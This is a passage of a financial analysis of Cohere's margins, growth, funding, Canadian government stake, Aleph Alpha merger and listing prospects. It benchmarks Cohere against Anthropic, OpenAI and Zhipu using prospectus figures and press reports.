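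An audit matters too, though unaudited figures are sometimes accurate. In December 2025 Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, according to press reports used by the research group Epoch AI, and the final figure was $4.6 billion. Definitions can cause bigger errors than a missing audit, as with OpenAI's two annualised figures, which differ by about $18 billion. Cohere's 70% figure is unaudited and has no published definition.

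### Anthropic's margin in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Anthropic defines "compute efficiency" as revenue divided by total spending on computing and infrastructure. The table combines Tully's figures with those from the research firm Sacra's page *Anthropic*. The amounts for the last quarter of 2025 and the computing cost for the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtraction or from the published ratios.

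| Period | Revenue | Computing cost | Revenue per $1 of computing | Share of revenue left after all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 | −72% |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | About $3.0 billion | About $0.68 | About −47% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | 28% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 52% |
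| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | 42% |

The last column gives an approximate minimum for gross margin, because the computing cost includes training new models as well as answering customers' requests. If Anthropic had spent all $5.6 billion in the second quarter on serving customers, its gross margin would have been 52% before support and other small direct costs. Any part of that sum spent on training raises the true margin above 52%.

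The ratio fell in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. An operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in the third, though third-quarter costs included about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. The company's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half is a poor measure of the business's performance, because most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of what it owed those investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

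*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo's article for The Information, discusses a much higher margin. The 85% can't be Anthropic's margin after all computing costs, which was at most 52% in any quarter. It could only cover a narrower set of costs, most likely those of serving customers. For that margin to reach 85%, Anthropic could have spent at most $1.7 billion, or 31%, of its second-quarter computing bill on serving customers. In the third quarter, the limit would have been $2.5 billion, or 26%.

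Anthropic's 2025 figures suggest a realistic share of its computing bill for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving customers, based on The Information's reporting of a 40% gross margin, and lists $4.1 billion for training separately. Serving customers therefore took about 40% of the $6.8 billion total. The prospectus implies a computing bill of about $7.4 billion, which would lower the share to 37%. The next table applies different shares to 2026.

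| Share of computing spent on serving customers | Margin, April–June 2026 | Margin, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 60% | 71% | 65% |
| 40% (about the 2025 share) | 81% | 77% |
| 30% | 86% | 83% |

An 85% margin is possible but would need a lower share than in 2025. The 85% figure might exclude computing for free users, or cover only one way of selling Claude, such as direct sales to developers. An investor should find out which costs it includes before comparing it with Cohere's 70%. The change from 40% to 85% may also exaggerate the improvement if the two figures count different costs.

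Even so, Anthropic's margin has clearly risen a lot. Even if none of the second quarter's computing had gone to training, the margin would have been 12 points above the 40% reported for 2025. The economist Brad DeLong reconstructs the reasoning of industry analysts who think the margin on running Claude rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year, as hardware and software became more efficient. Their estimate fits the table well.

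### OpenAI's 2025 accounts and early 2026

According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the technology writer Ed Zitron reported on OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which OpenAI had not filed, and the Financial Times verified his reporting in June 2026. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, and most of the extra $40 billion or so apparently came from revaluing financial instruments, as at Anthropic.

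None of those figures is a gross margin either, because the $34 billion includes research, sales and administration. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, in the newsletter aiafterhours, gives a gross margin of 33% for OpenAI alongside Anthropic's 40%. A 33% margin on the audited revenue means OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on serving customers. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing, received about 81% of that, or roughly $7 billion. OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion in all, close to half of its total costs, so about $10 billion went to things other than serving customers, presumably mostly research.

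ChatGPT's free users may also lower OpenAI's margin, because they use computing but pay nothing. If a third of the $8.8 billion went on free users, and OpenAI counted that share as sales and marketing instead, its gross margin would rise from 33% to 55%. Cohere has no consumer app, so it avoids this cost. That is an advantage of its business model, but it doesn't show that Cohere's models are cheaper to run.

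The newer evidence on OpenAI is more limited. The newsletter Augment Pulse repeats The Information's report that OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to thesynthesisai, OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to about 33% in early 2026, while the cost of running its models quadrupled in a year. The two newsletters seem to place the 33% in different periods, so it is unclear whether the margin was still falling in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has roughly doubled since the first quarter, and its margin could also have changed a lot.

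### Does Cohere's margin advantage still hold?

For 2025, the reported gross margins favour Cohere by a wide margin.

| Company | Gross margin for 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | About 70% | Investor memo seen by CNBC |
| Zhipu | 41% | Published annual results |
| Anthropic | About 40% | Press report used by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | About 33% | Press figure relayed by newsletters |

Most of Cohere's margin lead probably comes from the fact that most of its customers pay for their own computing, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pay for the computing behind almost everything they sell. Private deployment doesn't guarantee a high margin, though, as Zhipu's 41% margin on a similar mix of business shows.

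Adding the customers' hardware to Cohere's revenue and costs makes the comparison fairer. The estimates so far put Cohere's 2025 revenue at $120 million, including $102 million from private deployments, and its gross profit at $84 million. The table shows what the figures would be if Cohere had supplied those customers with hardware at cost.

| Customers' hardware cost per $1 paid to Cohere | Amount added to revenue and costs | Cohere's gross margin |
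|---|---|---|
| None counted | $0 | 70% |
| $0.25 | $26 million | 58% |
| $0.50 | $51 million | 49% |
| $0.70 | $71 million | 44% |
| $1.00 | $102 million | 38% |

Cohere's fee of $34.25 an hour for Command A on Amazon's marketplace suggests which row is realistic. If each machine has eight H100 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each, the hardware costs $24 an hour, or $0.70 for every dollar of the fee. Cohere's margin would then have been about 44%, only four points above Anthropic's. This estimate is rough, since large customers negotiate lower fees and many already own their machines. But it suggests that Cohere's 30-point lead in 2025 came mostly from selling software without hardware, and only slightly from running models more cheaply.

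Private deployment should still make Cohere's margin steadier than Anthropic's, even if it is no higher. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic has committed to huge computing bills while its customers can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic would have to pay for idle chips and its margin would shrink. Private deployment spares Cohere most of that risk.

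By mid-2026 Cohere had probably lost its margin lead over Anthropic, even on the usual measure that ignores customers' hardware. Anthropic's margin was above 70% in the second quarter if serving customers took less than 62% of its computing, and in the third quarter if it took less than 52%. That share was about 40% in 2025, but it may have risen since because customers' use of Claude has grown so quickly. At a share of 60%, Anthropic's margin would have been slightly above Cohere's in the second quarter and slightly below it in the third. Cohere may still be ahead, but not by 30 points, because its third-quarter lead would have been only about 28 points even if Anthropic had spent nothing on training.

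Cohere's gross margin for 2026 is not public, so even this comparison uses a 2025 figure for Cohere and an early-2026 figure for OpenAI. Cohere's margin could have since improved with more efficient models or fallen because of installation work and Model Vault. Cohere probably still leads OpenAI, which would have had to more than double its early-2026 margin to catch up.

### Growth and scale

Anthropic was much larger than Cohere at the start of 2025 and has grown faster since. The investment site Inter Capital puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion a year later and $47 billion by late May 2026.

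| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Cohere's ARR | Anthropic's size relative to Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | About $50 million | 20 times |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $240 million | 38 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $68 billion (quarterly revenue × 4) | About $400 million (estimate) | 170 times |

Cohere's annualized revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, which would be exceptional in most industries, but Anthropic's grew ninefold. Small companies normally find it easier to grow quickly in percentage terms, so Cohere's slower growth is hard to explain by its size.

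Anthropic's published run rates also agree well with its later accounts. Its second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it gave in late May. Cohere's ARR has not been checked against accounts in this way. The two measures also differ in what they count, since usage charges provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions only 21%. Under the strictest definition of ARR, which counts only subscriptions, Anthropic's would have averaged about $9 billion over that period, still 23 times Cohere's ARR in September.

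Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Working from an early estimate of 45%, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this "not good growth" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and attributes the slowdown partly to users' disappointment with several Claude models and to stronger competition from OpenAI. The 47% was still more than double Cohere's estimated 18% a quarter. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, about 13 times what Cohere sells in a year.

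More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of $2.2 million each. Cohere's 300 customers average about $1.3 million of ARR, so its typical customer isn't much smaller than one of Anthropic's large ones. The main difference is that Anthropic has about 40 times as many large customers as Cohere has customers in total, plus roughly 40 million smaller customers who provide the remaining 26% of its revenue.

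Anthropic's existing customers have also increased their spending faster than Cohere's could have. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which Lorica attributes to customers who started small. Cohere's total ARR, including revenue from new customers, grew to only about 2.65 times the previous year's level. Cohere's net revenue retention was therefore below about 265%, unless its ARR growth was well above the published "more than 165%", and any revenue from new customers lowers that limit.

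Some of Anthropic's revenue is less dependable. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers that Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms provided another 5% to 7%, which it could lose by enforcing its rules. But that 5% to 7% amounts to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least four times Cohere's ARR.

These figures also suggest that Cohere is losing ground in the business market even though it is growing quickly. PitchBook puts the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%. If that share held in both periods, businesses paid Anthropic about $3.7 billion in 2025 and $13.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cohere's recognised revenue was perhaps $120 million in 2025 and $90 million in that quarter. For every $100 that businesses paid Anthropic, Cohere therefore earned about $3.30 in 2025 and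 about 70 cents in the third quarter of 2026. Counting the hardware that Cohere's customers buy separately would raise the later figure to perhaps $1.10. Cohere's share of the whole market must be smaller, because OpenAI, Google and others also sell to businesses.

Zhipu is closer to Cohere in size. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $135 million at seven yuan to the dollar, and Cohere probably recognised about $140 million. But by August Zhipu's ARR was $1.6 billion, about four times Cohere's. If all of that earned a 24% gross margin, about what analysts expect from Zhipu's cloud business, Zhipu's gross profit would be $384 million a year. Cohere's would be $280 million, at a 70% margin on $400 million, so Cohere could have less money for research despite its higher margin.

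### Does Cohere serve buyers that the large labs cannot?

Cohere could do well with a small share of the market if its customers can't easily buy from the large labs. Anthropic sells Claude through its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms. A defence contractor that needs a model on machines cut off from outside networks can't use an ordinary cloud service, and Cohere designs its products for such customers. Some organisations that need less secrecy also have strict rules about where their data go, and Mowshowitz mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model, which the prospectus also discusses.

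Cohere's customers may also be more committed. Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September 2026, which is only about two and a half months of sales at its third-quarter pace. Many of its large customers can cut spending without waiting for a contract to end. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, the legal AI company, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own legal product. If Cohere's multi-year contracts have an average of two years left, it has up to 24 months of revenue under contract, or about ten times as much as Anthropic relative to its size. An investor should ask Cohere how much revenue it has under contract, because that figure would be good evidence for the strongest part of its case.

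But many of Cohere's customers can and do buy from the large labs. PwC, a Cohere customer, is also deploying Claude internally and including it in client work. A large firm can keep its most sensitive documents on a private Cohere system and use Claude for everything else, in which case Cohere gets only part of the budget. The large labs have also begun to offer models that run outside their own cloud services. Since 2025 Google has sold a version of its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, and that year OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run.

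The more direct threat comes from other open models, which companies can install on their own servers without paying Cohere. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 13 times as many as Command A+. According to Sacra, American hosting companies offer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data. That removes one common objection to a Chinese model, though a government may still refuse to use it because of its origin.

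Command A+'s advantage over a model of that size is that it needs less hardware. With 4-bit storage, Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1,400 GB, so a customer would need at least 18 H100 chips to hold them, whereas Command A+ needs two. Since changing its strategy in 2024, Cohere hasn't tried to match the largest models at every task. For a bank that wants to search its own contracts, a smaller model that finds the right clause is good enough, and general rankings are a poor guide to which model does this best. The bank would learn more by testing each model on a few hundred of its own documents and comparing the errors with the cost of the chips.

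Cohere can't let its models fall too far behind its competitors', though. Models less than about six months old provided more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which shows how quickly customers switch to better models. A bank with a private installation will switch more slowly, but its employees will notice if the model at work is much worse than the one they use at home.

Falling prices are a further risk for Cohere. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or one and a half times Cohere's yearly sales. Anthropic could absorb that and still grow by 47%. Cohere couldn't match such cuts for long, so it needs customers who will pay more for control over their data.

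## Testing the claim that Cohere needs less capital

In a February 2026 memo reported by CNBC, Cohere called its business model "capital-efficient" because customers or cloud companies supply the hardware and computing power grows only with demand. Cohere said this leaves more money for research and winning customers. Eight months later, it announced a funding round of up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion), more than three times its total previous funding.

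A company can need less money than OpenAI by being much smaller, so a more useful test is how much outside money Cohere needs for each dollar of revenue, and whether it must commit that money before customers sign up.

### How a 70% margin can go with large losses

Gross margin excludes training, which the University of Toronto article gave in 2024 as the reason that most AI start-ups were losing money.

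At a 70% gross margin, Cohere would earn a gross profit of $168 million a year if all $240 million of its ARR turned into revenue and stayed at the level of December 2025. The estimated $120 million of revenue recognised in 2025 gives only $84 million. GuruFocus, an investment site, put Cohere's staff at about 450 across seven offices in autumn 2025. If we assume an average of $250,000 each, including benefits, pay alone would have come to about $112.5 million, which exceeds the year's estimated gross profit.

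| | 2025 (estimated revenue) | A full year at December's ARR |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit at 70% | $84 million | $168 million |
| Pay for 450 staff | $113 million | $113 million |
| Left for training, marketing and offices | −$29 million | $55 million |

The table may slightly overstate the pay bill, because the cost of revenue could already include some installation engineers. Even so, $55 million would rent only about 2,100 H100 chips for a year of training at $3 an hour each, with nothing left for marketing or offices.

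Cohere's training costs aren't public, but OpenAI's results show how high they would have to be for Cohere to lose as much relative to revenue. In 2025 OpenAI had an operating loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, Cohere would have lost $192 million, which means spending about $163 million on training and other costs besides pay. That is enough to rent about 6,200 H100s all year. Cohere was training fairly small models, so it probably spent less, and the memo's claim that Cohere was more efficient than its rivals was probably fair for 2025, at least against OpenAI.

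It was still a loss-making company with several years of losses ahead. In October 2025 Gomez was aiming for profit by 2029. How hard that will be depends mostly on how much Cohere chooses to spend on research, sales and administration:

Revenue needed to break even = yearly spending on everything except delivery ÷ gross margin

The last column below shows how fast ARR would have to grow from about $400 million in September 2026 for Cohere to earn that revenue in 2029. It assumes that revenue keeps up with ARR and that the margin stays at 70%.

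| Spending in 2029 | Revenue needed | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0.7 billion | 23% |
| $1 billion | $1.4 billion | 59% |
| $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion | 84% |
| $2 billion | $2.9 billion | 104% |

Cohere grew roughly 18% a quarter in 2026, which would be 94% a year if it continued. At that rate, Cohere could spend about $1.7 billion in 2029 and still break even. But few companies grow that fast for three years, and Gomez gave the 2029 date a year before Cohere sought another $5 billion. A company with that much money will be tempted to spend it on better models and become profitable later.

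### What Cohere had raised by the end of 2025

| Date | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | $40 million | Series A, led by Index Ventures |
| February 2022 | $125 million | Series B, led by Tiger Global |
| June 2023 | $270 million | Series C, with Oracle among the investors |
| July 2024 | $500 million | Series D, at a $5.5 billion valuation |
| August 2025 | $500 million | Led by Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, at $6.8 billion |
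| September 2025 | $100 million | Extension of the August round, at about $7 billion |

Most of these figures come from Sacra, but the June 2023 amount comes from Fundbat, a site that compiles funding data. The rounds add up to a little over $1.5 billion, close to the $1.6 billion that GuruFocus gives. Cohere had raised about $6.40 for every dollar of ARR it had at the end of 2025. The total is small compared with the largest labs' costs. Anthropic's computing bill for 2025 alone was nearly five times as much.

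Cohere's funding already included government money. Cohere said its August 2025 round included PSP Investments, which manages pensions for Canadian federal employees. Bloomberg Government reported that the September extension came from Nexxus Capital Management and the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada.

Cohere received more telling support in December 2024, when it became the first company to benefit from Canada's C$2 billion programme for domestic AI computing. BetaKit reported that Cohere would receive C$240 million, about $170 million, towards a multibillion-dollar data centre in Canada. The agreement runs from March 2025 to April 2049, according to the official record, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*. The government expects the money to attract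 a data centre company, with Cohere as the main tenant, and to give other Canadian AI developers access to the machines.

The record's full title also covers an "annotator workforce" for training language models, meaning people who write and label examples for the models to learn from. So more than a year before the memo, Cohere had arranged for taxpayers to help pay for training, the cost that private deployment does not reduce. The memo could still be true, but Cohere needed less private capital partly because it had public funding.

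### The Aleph Alpha merger and other acquisitions

When Cohere announced its merger with Aleph Alpha in April 2026, Schwarz Group committed €500 million (about $600 million) to Cohere's next funding round. Sacra calls the money "structured financing", a term that usually means the investor gets protections ordinary shareholders don't have, such as being repaid first. If Schwarz Group gets such protections, its commitment is less like an ordinary purchase of shares.

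The companies signed the final agreement on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reported that it was subject to regulatory approval. On 29 October Rieger described the acquisition as still in its final steps, and by early December there was no report that it had closed. Until it does, Cohere's accounts shouldn't include Aleph Alpha's revenue or costs.

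The merged company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news summary, adds that Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will focus on research and that Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's joint chief executive, will become Cohere's chief operating officer. In its own announcement, Cohere (2026) promised to invest in Canada and Germany and mentioned "governance safeguards" to protect their digital sovereignty.

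*Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a value of $20 billion, which must be for the combined company because Aleph Alpha is tiny by comparison. CFi.CN puts Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue at under €1 million. That figure is old, and the company has since moved from building large models to software that fits AI into its customers' systems, which may sell better. But Cohere is clearly buying people, German customers and access to European governments more than revenue. The merger will probably increase Cohere's losses in the short run, because it adds another company's payroll.

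Schwarz could reduce Cohere's computing bill. According to CFi.CN, Schwarz's STACKIT cloud will supply the merged company with computing power, and the group is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. If Cohere can rent part of the centre as needed, it won't have to build its own. If it has to promise Schwarz a minimum payment, the effect on its finances would be much like that of owning the machines.

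The other European acquisition is AISLE, a Czech start-up that uses AI for cybersecurity. Rieger wrote that Cohere had bought it in October 2026, but other coverage described only a letter of intent, which normally lets either side withdraw. No price is public. Earlier, in May 2025, Cohere confirmed that it had acquired Cognosys, a Vancouver developer of AI agents, to add its Ottogrid software to North. According to BetaKit, Cohere founders Gomez and Zhang had both invested in Cognosys, so Cohere was buying a company they partly owned. The deal was probably too small to matter to Cohere's finances, but a prospectus would normally have to disclose such a deal if the sum were significant.

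### The Series E of October 2026

On 29 October Cohere announced the "initial close" of its Series E, meaning that the first investors had completed their part of the round. Schwarz companies lead the round. Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government are new investors, while Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures are investing again. Cohere called the round the largest private financing ever by a Canadian technology company, Dina reports. In September the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, had reported talks about raising $2 billion to $3 billion, so the target grew by at least two-thirds within weeks.

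The two valuations in the press are consistent with each other. Bloomberg gave $20.5 billion pre-money, or before adding the new investment, while Cohere gave C$35.7 billion:

C$35.7 billion − C$7 billion = C$28.7 billion ≈ $20.5 billion

Cohere's figure is therefore post-money and assumes the company raises the full C$7 billion. If it raised C$4 billion on the same terms, the post-money valuation would be C$32.7 billion. Sacra calls the valuation "prospective", but Trinh reports C$36 billion as Cohere's current value.

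Cohere declined to say how much it has secured, though François Chadwick, its finance chief, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". Schwarz's $600 million and the government's maximum of $1.14 billion total about $1.7 billion, a little over a third of the target. For "most of it" to be true, other investors must have put in at least another $760 million or so, even if Cohere counts every dollar the government might pay.

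The Prime Minister of Canada says Ottawa will pay its share, up to C$1.6 billion, in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises. An analyst should therefore separate the money committed from the cash received, because Cohere could have most of the round committed but have received only a fraction of it.

In return, Cohere has agreed to stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, though it can still have a second headquarters in Berlin. By 2030, it will create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) to additional computing infrastructure there. It has also agreed to fund research partnerships, to create openings for students and recent graduates, and to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

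The computing promise alone is larger than the government's maximum investment. Ottawa is in effect helping to pay for machines that Cohere must put in Canada, and private investors will have to cover the rest of that cost, as well as staff costs.

A week after the announcement, Cohere said it would invest more than C$4 billion in research and infrastructure in Canada. That total covers 2024 to 2031, so Cohere has already spent some of it, although Trinh presents it as future spending. It also very likely includes the C$1.7 billion rather than adding to it. Spread evenly over eight years, the total comes to about $355 million a year. In the same statement, Cohere promised more than 1,500 Canadian jobs by 2031, about 1,000 of them technical. These appear to be the jobs in the government's list, with a deadline up to a year later.

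### Has Cohere given up the low-capital model?

These events could mean that Cohere has joined the race it told investors it was avoiding. In late 2024 Gomez said the company would concentrate on smaller, tailored models. In August 2025 it said it did not aim to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at almost any mental task, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*. By October 2026 it was raising money to support what Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* called an "ambition to build frontier AI models". The government also expects the money to produce "far more advanced models".

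The infrastructure promise also conflicts with the memo's claim that computing power grows only with demand, because Cohere has promised a minimum amount by a fixed date regardless of demand. If it spent the $1.2 billion evenly over four years, it would pay $300 million a year, more than the $280 million of annual gross profit it would make at September's ARR. Sacra describes the plan as "a capital-intensive commitment" added to the existing business.

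The other reading is that the business model hasn't changed and the new money pays for training, which always needed capital. The infrastructure savings that the memo described, like those that Asplund attributes to private deployment, are on inference (answering requests), not training. A bank that runs North on its own servers will still pay for those servers. According to Sacra's account of the Series E, Cohere will use the money for "long-term training compute infrastructure", as well as for new products and expansion abroad.

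*Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Gomez said in September 2026 that Cohere would not design its own chips, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cohere seems to be renting at least some of its capacity. It lists a C$309 million (about $220 million) deal with Bell for GPU cloud services, which will let its models run on Canadian machines. If Cohere is paying, the deal amounts to more than half of a year's ARR, but it spares Cohere from buying and housing the chips.

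The second reading fits the facts better, with one large qualification. Customers still seem to bear most of the cost of inference, and nothing in the Series E changes that. But the memo presented the whole company as safe from overspending, which was only ever true of inference. A company has to pay for training hardware long before it knows whether customers will want the model. If sales disappoint, Cohere will be left with expensive machines, much as a frontier lab would.

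Cohere still operates on a much smaller scale than Anthropic. Its $1.2 billion of infrastructure, spread over about four years, equals roughly 11 days of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026. But relative to sales, Cohere no longer looks frugal. If it fills the Series E, it will have raised about $6.5 billion, or $16 for every dollar of ARR in September 2026, compared with $6.40 at the end of 2025. Part of the increase is due to timing, because the money is meant to last for years and ARR should grow meanwhile. To get back to $6.40 without raising more, Cohere would need ARR of about $1 billion, which it would reach in early 2028 if ARR grew 18% a quarter.

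Gross margin won't show whether the bet is working. If the machines last five years, $1.2 billion of hardware costs $240 million a year in depreciation. Cohere would normally record that as a research expense as long as it uses the machines for training, so it could report a steady 70% margin while the new hardware consumed most of its gross profit. An investor would learn more from operating cash flow, equipment spending and the amount of computing Cohere has contracted to buy in future years. Those figures would also show whether it is reserving machines for training or preparing to host more of its customers' daily work.

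Competition may have left Cohere little choice. CFi.CN reports that Mistral, a French developer that also sells to organisations wary of American suppliers, raised €3 billion in September 2026. A company that sells independence from the largest labs still needs models that customers find good enough, and keeping up now costs every developer more.

### The argument over public money

The government's stake was controversial from the start. *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Riehl, 2026) covered the reaction within four days. The opposition Conservatives called on the government to publish the terms and asked why it needed to invest at all (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*).

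The second question is hard for the government to answer, because it says it is investing on a commercial basis alongside private investors. If those investors were willing to buy at a valuation of $20.5 billion, Cohere could presumably have raised the money without taxpayers. If they weren't, the government may be paying too much. It could be paying for something private investors don't value, such as keeping the company in Canada, but then the investment isn't purely commercial, and voters can reasonably ask how much that benefit costs.

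Ministers have mostly justified the investment as a way to keep companies in Canada. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, sees equity stakes as part of a wider strategy to stop the country's leading AI companies from leaving. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called Cohere the "poster child" for government investment and expects the state to do more to create national champions (Nichols, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). Prime Minister Carney argued instead that Canadians need AI they can govern themselves, and that a stake lets them share in the profits if Cohere does well.

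Taking shares is better for taxpayers than another subsidy in one respect, because the C$240 million subsidy in 2024 bought no reported stake in Cohere. But the government is buying late. Cohere was valued at about $7 billion when the Business Development Bank of Canada invested in September 2025, roughly a third of the new pre-money valuation. If Ottawa pays the full C$1.6 billion on the announced terms and Cohere completes the round, it will own about 4.5% of the company. That would give it little say in how Cohere is run, so the promises on jobs and headquarters depend on the contract.

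The staged payments are the best protection the government has described, since it could withhold money if Cohere fell behind. But the main promises on jobs and computing aren't due until 2030, and if the government pays most of the money in the first year or two, it will have little left to withhold. So even someone who supports the investment could reasonably agree with the opposition's demand to see the terms. The government could publish the price it is paying per share, the payment dates and the penalties for broken promises without revealing Cohere's commercial secrets.

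## What stands between Cohere and a stock market listing

A listing would settle many of the doubts about Cohere's figures. Gomez has talked about one since October 2025, but Cohere had not announced a filing by early December 2026.

### From "soon" to "uncertain"

Cohere took its clearest step towards a listing in August 2025, when it hired François Chadwick, who had helped take Uber public, as its first chief financial officer. On 20 October it opened a tender offer that let current employees sell their shares to outside investors without waiting for an IPO or a takeover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025).

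On stage in London the next day, Gomez first said he didn't know when Cohere would list, and held up crossed fingers so as not to "jinx" it, according to BetaKit. He then said he thought it would be "soon", which sounds more like a hope than a schedule. He argued that investors would welcome a "pure play", meaning a company that does nothing but AI. At the time, they mostly had to invest in AI through big cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rival Cohere Looking to IPO ‘Soon,’ CEO Gomez Says* (2025) noted that Cohere's IPO would be one of the first by a developer of AI models.

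In February 2026, a week after the memo became public, Patience wrote that Cohere was eyeing an IPO that year. BetaKit was more cautious, writing that the company "flirts with an eventual public offering". Gomez had said "soon" but had never named a year.

By November 2026, Gomez was telling The Wall Street Journal that the timing was uncertain. *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (Rieger, 2026) reports that remark but not his reasons. The article suggests some: technology shares were falling, Cohere had just received government money, and the company seemed more interested in buying other companies. These are sensible guesses, but Gomez may have had other reasons.

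A listing in 2026 is now practically impossible. American rules require a company to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts formal meetings with investors. Even if Cohere published one on 7 December, the meetings couldn't begin until 22 December.

### How a Canadian company lists its shares

The main steps are much the same in New York and Toronto.

| Step | What happens | Cohere by early December 2026 |
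|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | An outside auditor checks two or three years of results | None published |
| Confidential draft | The company sends regulators a prospectus that the public can't see | None announced |
| Regulators' comments | Officials ask for clearer or fuller disclosure, and the company revises the draft | Not public at this stage |
| Public prospectus | Anyone can read the accounts, the risks and the main contracts | Not published |
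| Investor meetings | Managers and their banks present the company to large funds, usually for a week or two | Not started |
| Pricing | The company and its banks set the price, normally the evening before trading starts | Not reached |

Cohere may be further along than the last column suggests. Forge's *Cohere IPO*, a page on a marketplace for private companies' shares, stated at the end of October that Cohere had not yet filed. But a company can submit a confidential draft without announcing it, so Forge might not know about one. Cohere may also have had its accounts audited for years, since large investors usually insist on audits.

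For a New York listing, Cohere would send its draft to the SEC, which typically takes about four weeks to give its first comments. Two or three rounds of comments are normal. Cohere could probably file as a "foreign private issuer", which would let it use international accounting standards and skip the quarterly reports that American companies file. A Canadian company loses that status if US residents hold more than half of its votes and it has a strong American connection, such as a mostly American board or most of its assets in the United States. Cohere has many American investors and a second head office in San Francisco, so its lawyers would have to check whether it qualifies.

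The Ontario Securities Commission would lead the review for a Toronto listing, because Canada leaves securities regulation to the provinces. The commission also accepts confidential drafts of the prospectus. To sell shares in Québec, Cohere would need a French version.

Once a Canadian company has reported publicly for a year, the SEC will largely accept its Canadian documents. Lightspeed, a Montréal software company, listed in Toronto in 2019 and in New York in 2020. A company going public on both exchanges at once has to satisfy Canadian and US regulators, as the e-commerce company Shopify did in 2015.

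Gomez has said that Cohere would "list wherever" it can find capital, and he didn't rule out London, since he lives in the UK. New York has by far the most money for technology shares, so by that standard Cohere would list there. Ottawa's published conditions require Cohere to stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada but don't mention the exchange. A joint listing in New York and Toronto seems most likely, because skipping Toronto would be awkward for a company partly owned by Canadian taxpayers, and adding it costs fairly little.

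The public part of the listing process can take less than a month. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. It planned to start meeting investors in the week of 9 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, 24 days after the prospectus was published.

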